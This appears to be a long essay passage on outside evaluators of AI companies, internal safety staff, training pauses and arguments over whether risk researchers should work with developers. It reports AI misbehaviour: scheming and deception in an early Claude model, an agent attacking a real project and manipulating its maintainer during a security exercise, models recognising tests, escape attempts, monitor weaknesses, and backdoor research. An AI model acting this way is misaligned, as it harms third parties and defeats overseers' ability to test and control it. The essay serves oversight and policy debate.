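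He also said that companies should probably slow down now. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation two months earlier. He sits on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI and can delay a model's release. He gave the lectures as a private citizen.

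## External evaluators and safety staff at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Christiano, who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, left OpenAI in 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where a small team began testing new models for dangerous abilities. In December 2023 the team became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a separate non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR is the best-known external evaluator, meaning an organisation outside an AI company that tests its models or reviews its safety claims.

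OpenAI let the team that became METR test GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023, but only in early versions. The team said it couldn't judge the model reliably without access to the final version and the ability to train it further. By October 2026, six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, desks in the company's offices and access to its internal systems.

### Who sees what, and who can publish it

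Safety staff inside the companies see the most. They can study a model during training and object to a plan before outsiders hear of it. The company pays them, usually partly in shares, and decides what they may publish. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, who oversees its safety policy, is co-founder Sam McCandlish.

Government institutes have less access to the companies' work than internal safety staff do, but they don't need the companies' money. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, and the United States set up its own institute soon after. Both test some models before release but have no power to block one. Companies have mostly submitted their models voluntarily.

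KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of about $71 million. This funding makes it more independent than the Bureau of Mines was when General Motors paid for its study of leaded petrol. But METR can study only what a company agrees to show it. It has accepted restrictive terms and negotiated for better ones, whereas Yandell Henderson refused General Motors' terms in 1922.

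Those terms varied widely during 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review, although it cut nothing. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI hosted one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, and that the two wrote it a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. METR's latest agreement with Anthropic is much stronger, judging by the terms reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

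| Review | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents, July to August | Code, documents and some technical staff, under escort, for three weeks | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions themselves |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, published in October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact |
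| METR on Anthropic's research pace, August to October | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could say that it had |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, on biological and chemical weapons, under way in October | A narrow investigation | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October | About what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |

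Anthropic compares the METR team in its offices to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. However, METR is there by invitation, while a bank can't remove its inspectors. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but much of its research needs access that only AI companies can give.

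The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have all signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, but companies could still decline to invite an evaluator known for harsh reports. Days before Anthropic announced its new terms, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators published because they feared exposing their trade secrets.

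### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a good deal from talking to a company's safety staff, and a dispute at OpenAI has made those conversations riskier. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

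The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be largely true. A company can invite evaluators in and still forbid its staff to give them certain information. A researcher who thinks the evaluators need that information may break the rule in good faith. To judge the case, an outsider would have to know what the three passed on and what OpenAI had authorised them to share.

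In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is right, since employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator tend to say less. Five days after the announcement, METR proposed that AI companies let evaluators interview staff in private. The next day, Anthropic said it was encouraging its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

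### Outside findings and model releases

The clearest case of an outside evaluator objecting to a release dates from spring 2025. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even for use inside the company. Anthropic reported this advice in the model's system card, the document about abilities and risks that it publishes with each new model. The company trained the model further and released a later version in May. Anthropic's own testers had seen related problems in early versions, so the company would probably have trained the model further even without Apollo's advice.

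Most outside findings have led to repairs. In 2025 the American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The METR and Redwood researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, one of which could have hidden hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but the researchers had not checked the repairs. Earlier, in March 2026, a METR employee found new weaknesses at Anthropic in a similar three-week exercise.

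METR also recommended changes to the tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and later published OpenAI's response. Such advice is most useful before release, because a company can't recall a model once people have copied it.

There is no publicly known case of METR or a government institute stopping the release of a finished model. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026. The tests may still have been useful. The models may have been safe enough to release, and a company that knows a test is coming may fix the worst problems first.

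METR has argued since January 2025 that testing before release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only the company's own staff are using it. The gap between internal and public models has since become important. An evaluator who waited for a release would have missed three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and kept for internal use, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes.

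Testing a model can also create risks. In July 2026, during a computer security exercise run by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to manipulate its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

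The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model attacked no less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they believe the situation is real.

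Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had found a fault that Anthropic could try to correct in later models, but the improvement in those models can't be credited to the institute alone, because Anthropic was already studying this kind of misbehaviour.

### METR measures Anthropic's research pace

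Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold, which the company reaches when AI doubles the pace at which its models improve. The worry is that each model will help build a better one, until progress is too fast for anyone to check whether new models are safe.

In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the survey's sample, questions and framing made the results almost worthless as evidence about the overall risk. The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

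METR got far better evidence for its next assessment. From mid-August to late October, it studied unreleased models' scores, computing power figures and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, but two of its researchers met METR's team frequently and did analysis for them. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and published a shorter version on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

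METR started with an index that Anthropic uses to combine scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR looked for the cause, it was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute (the computing power used to train models) faster than before, and staff told it that AI was helping them work much more quickly.

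METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It thought help from AI now explained most of the speed-up. It saw no significant obstacle that would prevent further acceleration in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work and was not confident.

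The interviews are the weakest part of this evidence. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's models were improving only twice as fast. Some of the difference may be real, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish. But people are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The index is better evidence, although it covers only tasks with clear goals, and much of a researcher's work doesn't have clear goals.

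Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

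Six weeks earlier, METR's Ajeya Cotra had argued for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), on the grounds that companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from what they publish, and that outside scientists need the evidence to tell good evaluators from friendly ones. McCandlish's concern is reasonable for a technique that speeds up training, but it would not justify hiding how a company monitors its models. One way around the problem is to show the full report to people who don't build AI. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena it.

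### What Anthropic told the public

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold by then, and that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration overall.

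Anthropic wrote in the public version of its report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

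Nobody can measure research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible if read literally, but it left out the most important uncertainty, whether Anthropic had reached the threshold in its own policy.

On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its IPO filing with American regulators that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out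 that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the announcement is about where the research is heading.

METR probably influenced the announcement, but it was not the only influence. Anthropic had redacted METR's findings, so it knew them before the public did. An earlier amendment had warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company was also preparing to raise tens of billions of dollars from investors, who can sue a company that misleads them about a known risk. Fear of lawsuits may have encouraged openness, much as it helped the biologists at Asilomar agree.

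### Pauses and delays

By the time of METR's assessment, AI companies had already begun to slow some of their work. In September 2026 Cotra wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing reinforcement learning after models misbehaved in a series of incidents.

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, announced in August | Earlier incidents | Two weeks |
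| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, 20 September | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| Anthropic delays training of its next model, announced in November | No incident, according to its chief executive | At least six weeks |

One of the earlier incidents was a hacking episode involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated it and published its findings on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI announced the first pause, so OpenAI was responding to the incident rather than to METR's published report.

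The September pause had a more lasting result, because OpenAI changed its rules before or soon after it resumed work. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that its strongest models continually look for ways out of the systems that contain them so that staff can close the gaps. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also write a safety case, an argument from evidence that a model is safe enough. OpenAI reviews each model before its employees may use it and again before the public can.

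These rules are changes to safeguards. OpenAI lost 11 days and some convenience because of them, and they may prevent a repeat of the incident that led to them. But OpenAI wrote the rules itself and can relax them. An outsider would need access like METR's at Anthropic to check whether staff follow them when a deadline is close.

Anthropic's delay is more unusual because nothing had just gone wrong. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next model until January to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. Anthropic also paused the release of new frontier models, the most capable kind, to the general public until its filters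 against misuse improve.

The delay could be expensive. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic has $70.7 billion in purchases and leases due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing. Six weeks of that is about $8 billion, but the cost of the delay must be much lower, because most of the machines can serve customers or run smaller experiments in the meantime.

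For the same reason, the delay may not slow dangerous progress much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 per cent of its length. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the model they start in January may be better than the one they would have started in November. Other companies have not agreed to wait.

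The estimate measures only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent theft of its next model or to fix a fault in how it trains the model, the delay will have been worth far more than a few days. Nobody can judge that until Anthropic or METR publishes what Anthropic did.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic had once made a stronger commitment, promising in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It thanked METR's team, then part of Christiano's centre, for help with the policy. Within a week, METR had published a guide explaining the basic parts of such policies and why it found them promising. By February 2025, METR could list published safety policies from eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

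Few risk researchers have so directly affected how developers describe their duties, but the most demanding part of Anthropic's promise lasted only 29 months. In February 2026 the company withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally, a decision that critics cited in a public statement against it that November. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. The new policy put more weight on regular risk reports, including those METR later criticised.

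Anthropic delayed a training run nine months after dropping the old promise, but there is no public sign that it ever paused while the promise was in force. The delay goes against what the company seemed to be telling investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read its October filing to mean that it would accept evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. A voluntary delay is easier to announce than a binding one because Anthropic chose the length and need not repeat it.

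None of these decisions changed the direction of the technology. That might mean giving up the attempt to have AI build better AI, as the biologists gave up mirror bacteria. Mowshowitz describes that attempt as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, much of it extending to 2045, and would find it hard to pay for them with a less ambitious product.

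The closest measure is one Amodei announced alongside the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. If it finishes a new model every six weeks, roughly its pace in the summer and autumn of 2026, its researchers will spend two of every six weeks working with the previous one.

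## Arguments for and against close contact in AI

Anthropic has let outside evaluators into its offices and delayed a training run, but it is still trying to have AI build better AI. People who fear the result disagree about whether to keep working with such companies or campaign against them.

### Alexander's case for staying on good terms

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander took up a question his readers often asked, which was why people who feared AI didn't treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies. Writing on Astral Codex Ten, he imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which people from Exxon and Greenpeace all went to the same parties. He thought AI already worked like this, and he defended the arrangement:

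1. Several companies are racing to build AGI, and the world is safer if a careful one has a clear lead.
2. A campaign to shame AI companies would mostly slow the ones that can feel shame, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.
3. The lead would then pass to developers who care less about safety, such as Facebook.
4. People who fear AI should therefore not campaign against the companies.

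Using invented dates, he asked whether readers would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. He admitted that the answer might be different for a choice between 2030 and 2060, because thirty more years of research could transform safety.

Alexander also listed what safety advocates would lose through a hostile campaign. The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them the latest models. Safety research also needs to recruit AI researchers. Most of them had nothing against the field, but a campaign might make them see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

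Companies differ in how careful they are, but their rankings change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A campaigner who had followed Alexander's advice in 2022 and spared the careful companies would have had to keep revising the list of companies to spare.

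Alexander's argument also depends on how far ahead the careful companies are. Dario Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had probably given up much of "a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos models from February to June. If leads last months instead of years, Alexander is right that one company can't slow down for long without losing its place. But a careful company in front would also have only a few months to use for safety work, so its lead would help less than he hoped.

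Asking for a slowdown is also less hostile than it used to be. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over the risk of human extinction. Within days the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown themselves, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. They may have had mixed motives. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026), experts said the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight before selling shares. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

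### Shared knowledge and bridges

Another argument for contact is that risk researchers need access to AI systems. They can find many faults only by studying a system closely, and companies own the most capable ones. On this argument, researchers should work with those companies or inside them.

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 plan by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, to train a version of Claude with an open goal, such as answering questions helpfully, and a secret one, such as using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether RLHF would remove the secret goal. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan warned him not to assume it would fail. In January 2024 Anthropic published related experiments in which hidden behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models.

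Learning this required a capable model and the ability to retrain it. But Hubinger didn't need the best model, or an employer racing to build it. Outside evaluators now get some of the same access without building a model. Technical knowledge also passes in both directions between risk researchers and developers, as it did when OpenAI turned RLHF from a safety experiment into part of ChatGPT.

People at the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit founded in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology, have made a broader case for contact between technologists and risk researchers. They argue that technologists know what may soon be possible, risk researchers know more about what could go wrong, and each group misses what the other knows unless somebody brings them together. In 1999 the institute held a workshop that drafted guidelines for nanotechnology, including a rule that no artificial machine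 should be able to copy itself in the wild. Nobody has built such a machine, so the rule remains untested.

Mirror life is better evidence for early contact than AI is, because its developers changed their minds after hearing from immunologists. AI developers and risk researchers already know one another and often work for the same company, so a lack of contact is unlikely to be the problem.

### Grace's case for considering a slowdown

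Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied to Alexander in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022). Her argument has three premises:

1. People often slow down valuable technologies for reasons of safety or ethics.
2. Even a year or two of delay would help, because safety research continues, politics changes and the public may come round.
3. Nobody needs sabotage or a world treaty to slow AI. Funders can support other research, journals can limit what they publish, and chip makers can choose their customers.

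She concluded that people who fear AI should seriously consider slowing it down, and she tentatively guessed that some such efforts would be worthwhile.

Her examples of slowed technologies include nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. In the most striking example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. This shows that governments can hold back a valuable technology for decades, and that many people can die as a result. In several of her cases a regulator had the power to block the technology, which American regulators still lack for AI. President Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" meant to help China.

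Grace also doubted that AI is really an arms race. In a simple arms race, two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then added a 50 per cent chance that if anyone builds, both players lose 10 in a disaster. On average, your results are then:

| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
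|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **You build** | −1 | −6 |

Each player's best choice now is to do whatever the other does, so both will hold back if they trust each other and build if they don't.

Whether a player should build depends on the odds of disaster. With Grace's payoffs, a player should always build if the odds are below 45 per cent and never if they are above 90. But in those payoffs a disaster is no worse than losing to a rival. If it is ten times as bad, the lower threshold drops to about 8 per cent. The upper threshold stays at 90 per cent, because a rival who builds has already created the danger and in this game a second builder adds nothing to it. Players in the game therefore have a strong reason not to start a race, but a much weaker reason to stay out of one that a rival has begun.

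Contact between developers matters most between the two thresholds, where each developer would stop if it were sure the other would too. OpenAI's representatives said in September 2026 that the company had talked to others, including Anthropic and Google, about pausing. Risk researchers could help by checking that developers kept to an agreement.

In one of Grace's more complicated models, a developer's safety work is half as useful to its rival as to itself. With the settings she chose, the developer does best to put everything into safety, even though it will then certainly lose the race to a rival that does no safety work. She called these models flawed, and other settings give other answers.

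She disagreed most sharply with Alexander's description of safety advocates and AI companies as allies whom it would be wrong to betray. She wrote that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world, so asking them to be careful is cooperative. She argued that advocates who keep quiet because companies might cut off their access are acting out of fear of punishment rather than loyalty. People outside the safety community could also campaign for a slowdown even if its members preferred not to.

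Grace did not oppose contact. She suspected that people overrate the benefit of having someone with good values at a company, since a dangerous machine is dangerous no matter who turns it on, but she wrote, "I'd still pay a lot to be in the room to try." She also guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would slow AI down considerably, which would require someone to talk to them. Her argument counts against contact only when maintaining that contact requires staying silent about slowing AI down.

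### The "clean fossil fuel" objection

Alexander explained the closeness between AI safety researchers and AI developers mainly by its advantages. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* gives a less flattering explanation. In this account, both groups want a technological utopia and think AGI is the best way to get there. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to align AGI with human values. Safety researchers will therefore try to improve AGI and seldom ask whether anyone should build it.

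The post compares AI safety researchers with environmentalists who accept fossil fuels and try to make them cleaner, for example by removing sulphur from coal smoke or preventing oil spills. This similarity is why safety researchers so often go to work for AI companies or start their own. Other environmentalists want less economic activity, and a third group wants plenty of energy from other sources, such as the sun or nuclear power. AI Impacts would like to see more people act like the solar advocates, by trying to cure diseases or produce clean energy directly instead of building AGI and asking it to do so.

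This fits the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic well. It also explains why contact between AI developers and risk researchers has led to many safeguards but has not changed the goal.

The best reply is that a shared goal can make a warning more persuasive. Kate Adamala had wanted to build a mirror cell, and she helped to stop the project because she understood it and had no prejudice against it. Advocates of clean fossil fuels have also saved many lives, since sulphur from coal smoke kills people whether or not a country later switches to solar power. Alternatives to a risky technology also have to work. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without being anything like AGI, but general models have since done some of AI's most impressive work in mathematics, so it is harder to argue that specialised systems can deliver the same benefits.

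### Credibility, and the statement against Anthropic

Critics also argue that contact makes a company look safer than it is. Investors, recruits and the public trust a company more if respected risk researchers work with it, and that trust brings money and talent, which speed up AI development. Researchers who depend on the company for access or funding also become reluctant to criticise it. If the critics are right, researchers may help cause the harms they fear, even if they do good work inside the company.

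Alexander's own history of the field supports part of this. He wrote that when Anthropic raised $580 million in 2022, most of the money came from people who believed its promise to be careful.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors and staff. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' specific charges: that Anthropic advertises self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its promise to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the bills were in California and New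 York.

Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026) that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, also signed, so the institute's safety index doesn't come from a neutral source. Another signatory, the philosopher Huw Price, founded Ó hÉigeartaigh's centre in Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

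The statement's signers agree about Anthropic but disagree about AI. Dellinger (2026) points out in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* that Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, signed because he fears Anthropic will get governments to impose safety rules on everyone else. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of openly available models, agreed that Anthropic was seeking power but found the statement too strong to sign.

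Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked for a comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and there is no known direct answer since. But Amodei had replied at length to similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, in October. Mowshowitz reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei defended what he calls a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for the whole industry. He listed steps that had cost Anthropic money or goodwill:

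- It supported a Californian safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular.
- It kept its Mythos models from the general public for months while it improved their safeguards against hacking.
- It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control.
- Its filters against biological weapons are so strict that they block legitimate biologists, and competitors use this to sell against it.

He admitted some mistakes. For example, Anthropic had written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best explained by a misconfiguration, and later withdrew the claim.

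Anthropic has also responded to the charge about lobbying, at least for a draft federal bill that leaked in October. Critics objected that the bill would override important parts of state AI laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, promised to revise the draft and said Congress should override such laws only in exchange for a very strong national standard. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the draft fell well short of that standard.

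These answers show that Anthropic's concern for safety is more than branding, because a company that cared only about its image would not annoy so many biologists who are paying customers. They are weaker against the main charge, that Anthropic is racing to build what it warns about. The race to the top works only if rivals copy the leader's caution. Several rivals published safety policies after Anthropic did, but Anthropic has since dropped the most demanding promise in its own policy.

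The claim that Anthropic absorbs its critics is the hardest to test. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and organised the statement, wrote that numerous AI safety groups privately agreed with it but "felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding". He did not name the groups, so nobody can check this. The list of signers is consistent with his account, since many of the best-known are mathematicians, lawyers and authors who need neither Anthropic's models nor its money. But some safety groups may not have signed because they disagreed.

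The statement is also a small test of Alexander's argument. As he predicted, the campaign singled out a company that presents itself as careful. The signers made no similar statement against xAI, which had just failed the safety index and whose co-founder Igor Babuschkin signed this one. But Alexander's fear that shaming would make such a company lose its lead has not come true so far. Anthropic's share sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion. Twelve days after the statement, the company delayed its next training run, but Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September, so there is little reason to credit the signers for the delay.

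### Who should decide

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the narrowness of the group that studies existential risk. Both worked in the field, at Oxford and Cambridge. Their argument, applied to contact with AI companies, goes like this:

1. The most influential approach to existential risk combines three unusual beliefs. They are that humans should develop into something better, that the best future contains the most total happiness, and that effects on the distant future matter most.
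2. Few people hold all three.
3. Decisions about existential risk affect everyone.
4. A group with such beliefs should therefore not settle these questions for everyone else, whether alone or in private talks with developers.

To support the second premise, Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes this view of happiness. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of an association for transhumanists, who believe in improving on humans, 90 per cent were men.

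Risk researchers' beliefs can affect the advice they give developers. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to define existential risk, counted a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, and so would extinction in a nuclear war. A risk researcher who accepts this might advise a developer to delay AGI but could hardly advise the world to give it up for good.

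One reply is that people don't need unusual beliefs to object to extinction, and Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral views give reasons to prevent it. The signers of the 2026 statement don't share a philosophy. A wider group might also reach much the same decisions, as the residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did when they reviewed recombinant DNA research.

But the residents could have said no, whereas nobody has asked the public whether to build AGI, as Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* complains. Anthropic did help gather suggestions from about 1,000 Americans for changing the principles that guide Claude, but it was free to ignore those suggestions. Amodei says AI should be "governed by legitimate democratic processes" and favours some kind of joint oversight by elected governments. He thinks this would take years to arrange, but he has also written that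 powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

Obsolete confidently claims that no public would vote to build AGI. That is a guess, though a citizens' assembly of the kind it suggests could test it. The objection applies to both Alexander's careful companies and Grace's ten laboratory leaders, because the public would also have no part in an agreement between a few executives to slow down.

### Oil or aeroplanes

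The comparison with oil recurs throughout this debate, but Alexander also suggested that developing AI and making it safe might be complementary, like building aeroplanes and stopping them from crashing. Aircraft engineers and safety experts work side by side, and the safety experts are not generally seen as having sold out.

| | Oil | Airliners | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers most from the harm | People who didn't buy the oil, including later generations | Passengers and crew | Users, from everyday faults, but everyone in the worst case |
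| When the harm appears | Over decades | At once | At once for everyday faults, perhaps too late for a takeover |
| Whether safety helps sales | Rarely | Yes | For some kinds of safety |
| Whether better design can remove the harm | No, because burning oil always produces carbon dioxide | Mostly | Unknown |

AI resembles aviation when a fault harms the customer. People preferred InstructGPT because it did what they asked, and a company whose AI agent deletes a customer's files will lose business. Developers therefore have good commercial reasons to listen to researchers who can prevent such faults.

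The AI industry resembles the oil industry when the harm falls on people outside the company. Anthropic's strict biology filters protect the public from a weapon that a customer might make, but they also reduce the company's sales. A developer therefore has much the same reason to ignore a warning as an oil company had. But Exxon's executives publicly doubted their own scientists' findings, while the heads of AI companies talk openly about the risk of extinction. Because they already know about the danger, telling them about it again will not change much.

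An AI takeover fits neither comparison well. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied one crash after another, but the world might not get a second chance after losing control of AI. Edward Teller made a similar argument about nuclear reactors in the 1940s.

The most important difference between aviation and oil is whether better design can remove the harm, and AI Impacts thinks developers and safety researchers disagree about the same question for AI. AI would look more like aviation if serious misbehaviour became rarer with each generation of models and researchers could show that the models weren't just recognising the tests. It would look more like oil if developers kept training away one kind of cheating and finding a subtler kind in the next model. The evidence so far is mixed, since newer Claude models behaved better in the AI Security Institute's exercise but may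 have recognised it as a test.

Close contact would carry much less risk of capture if AI companies supported a law that let a regulator stop their models, and obeyed it even when they lost money by doing so. Airlines accept that a regulator can ground their planes, even though this costs them money, because every airline is subject to the same rule.

### Is AI still early?

All these arguments depend on how much people can still change AI. In Arthur's model, a technology becomes harder to change as its leading design gets further ahead. By that measure, AI is late in some respects and early in others.

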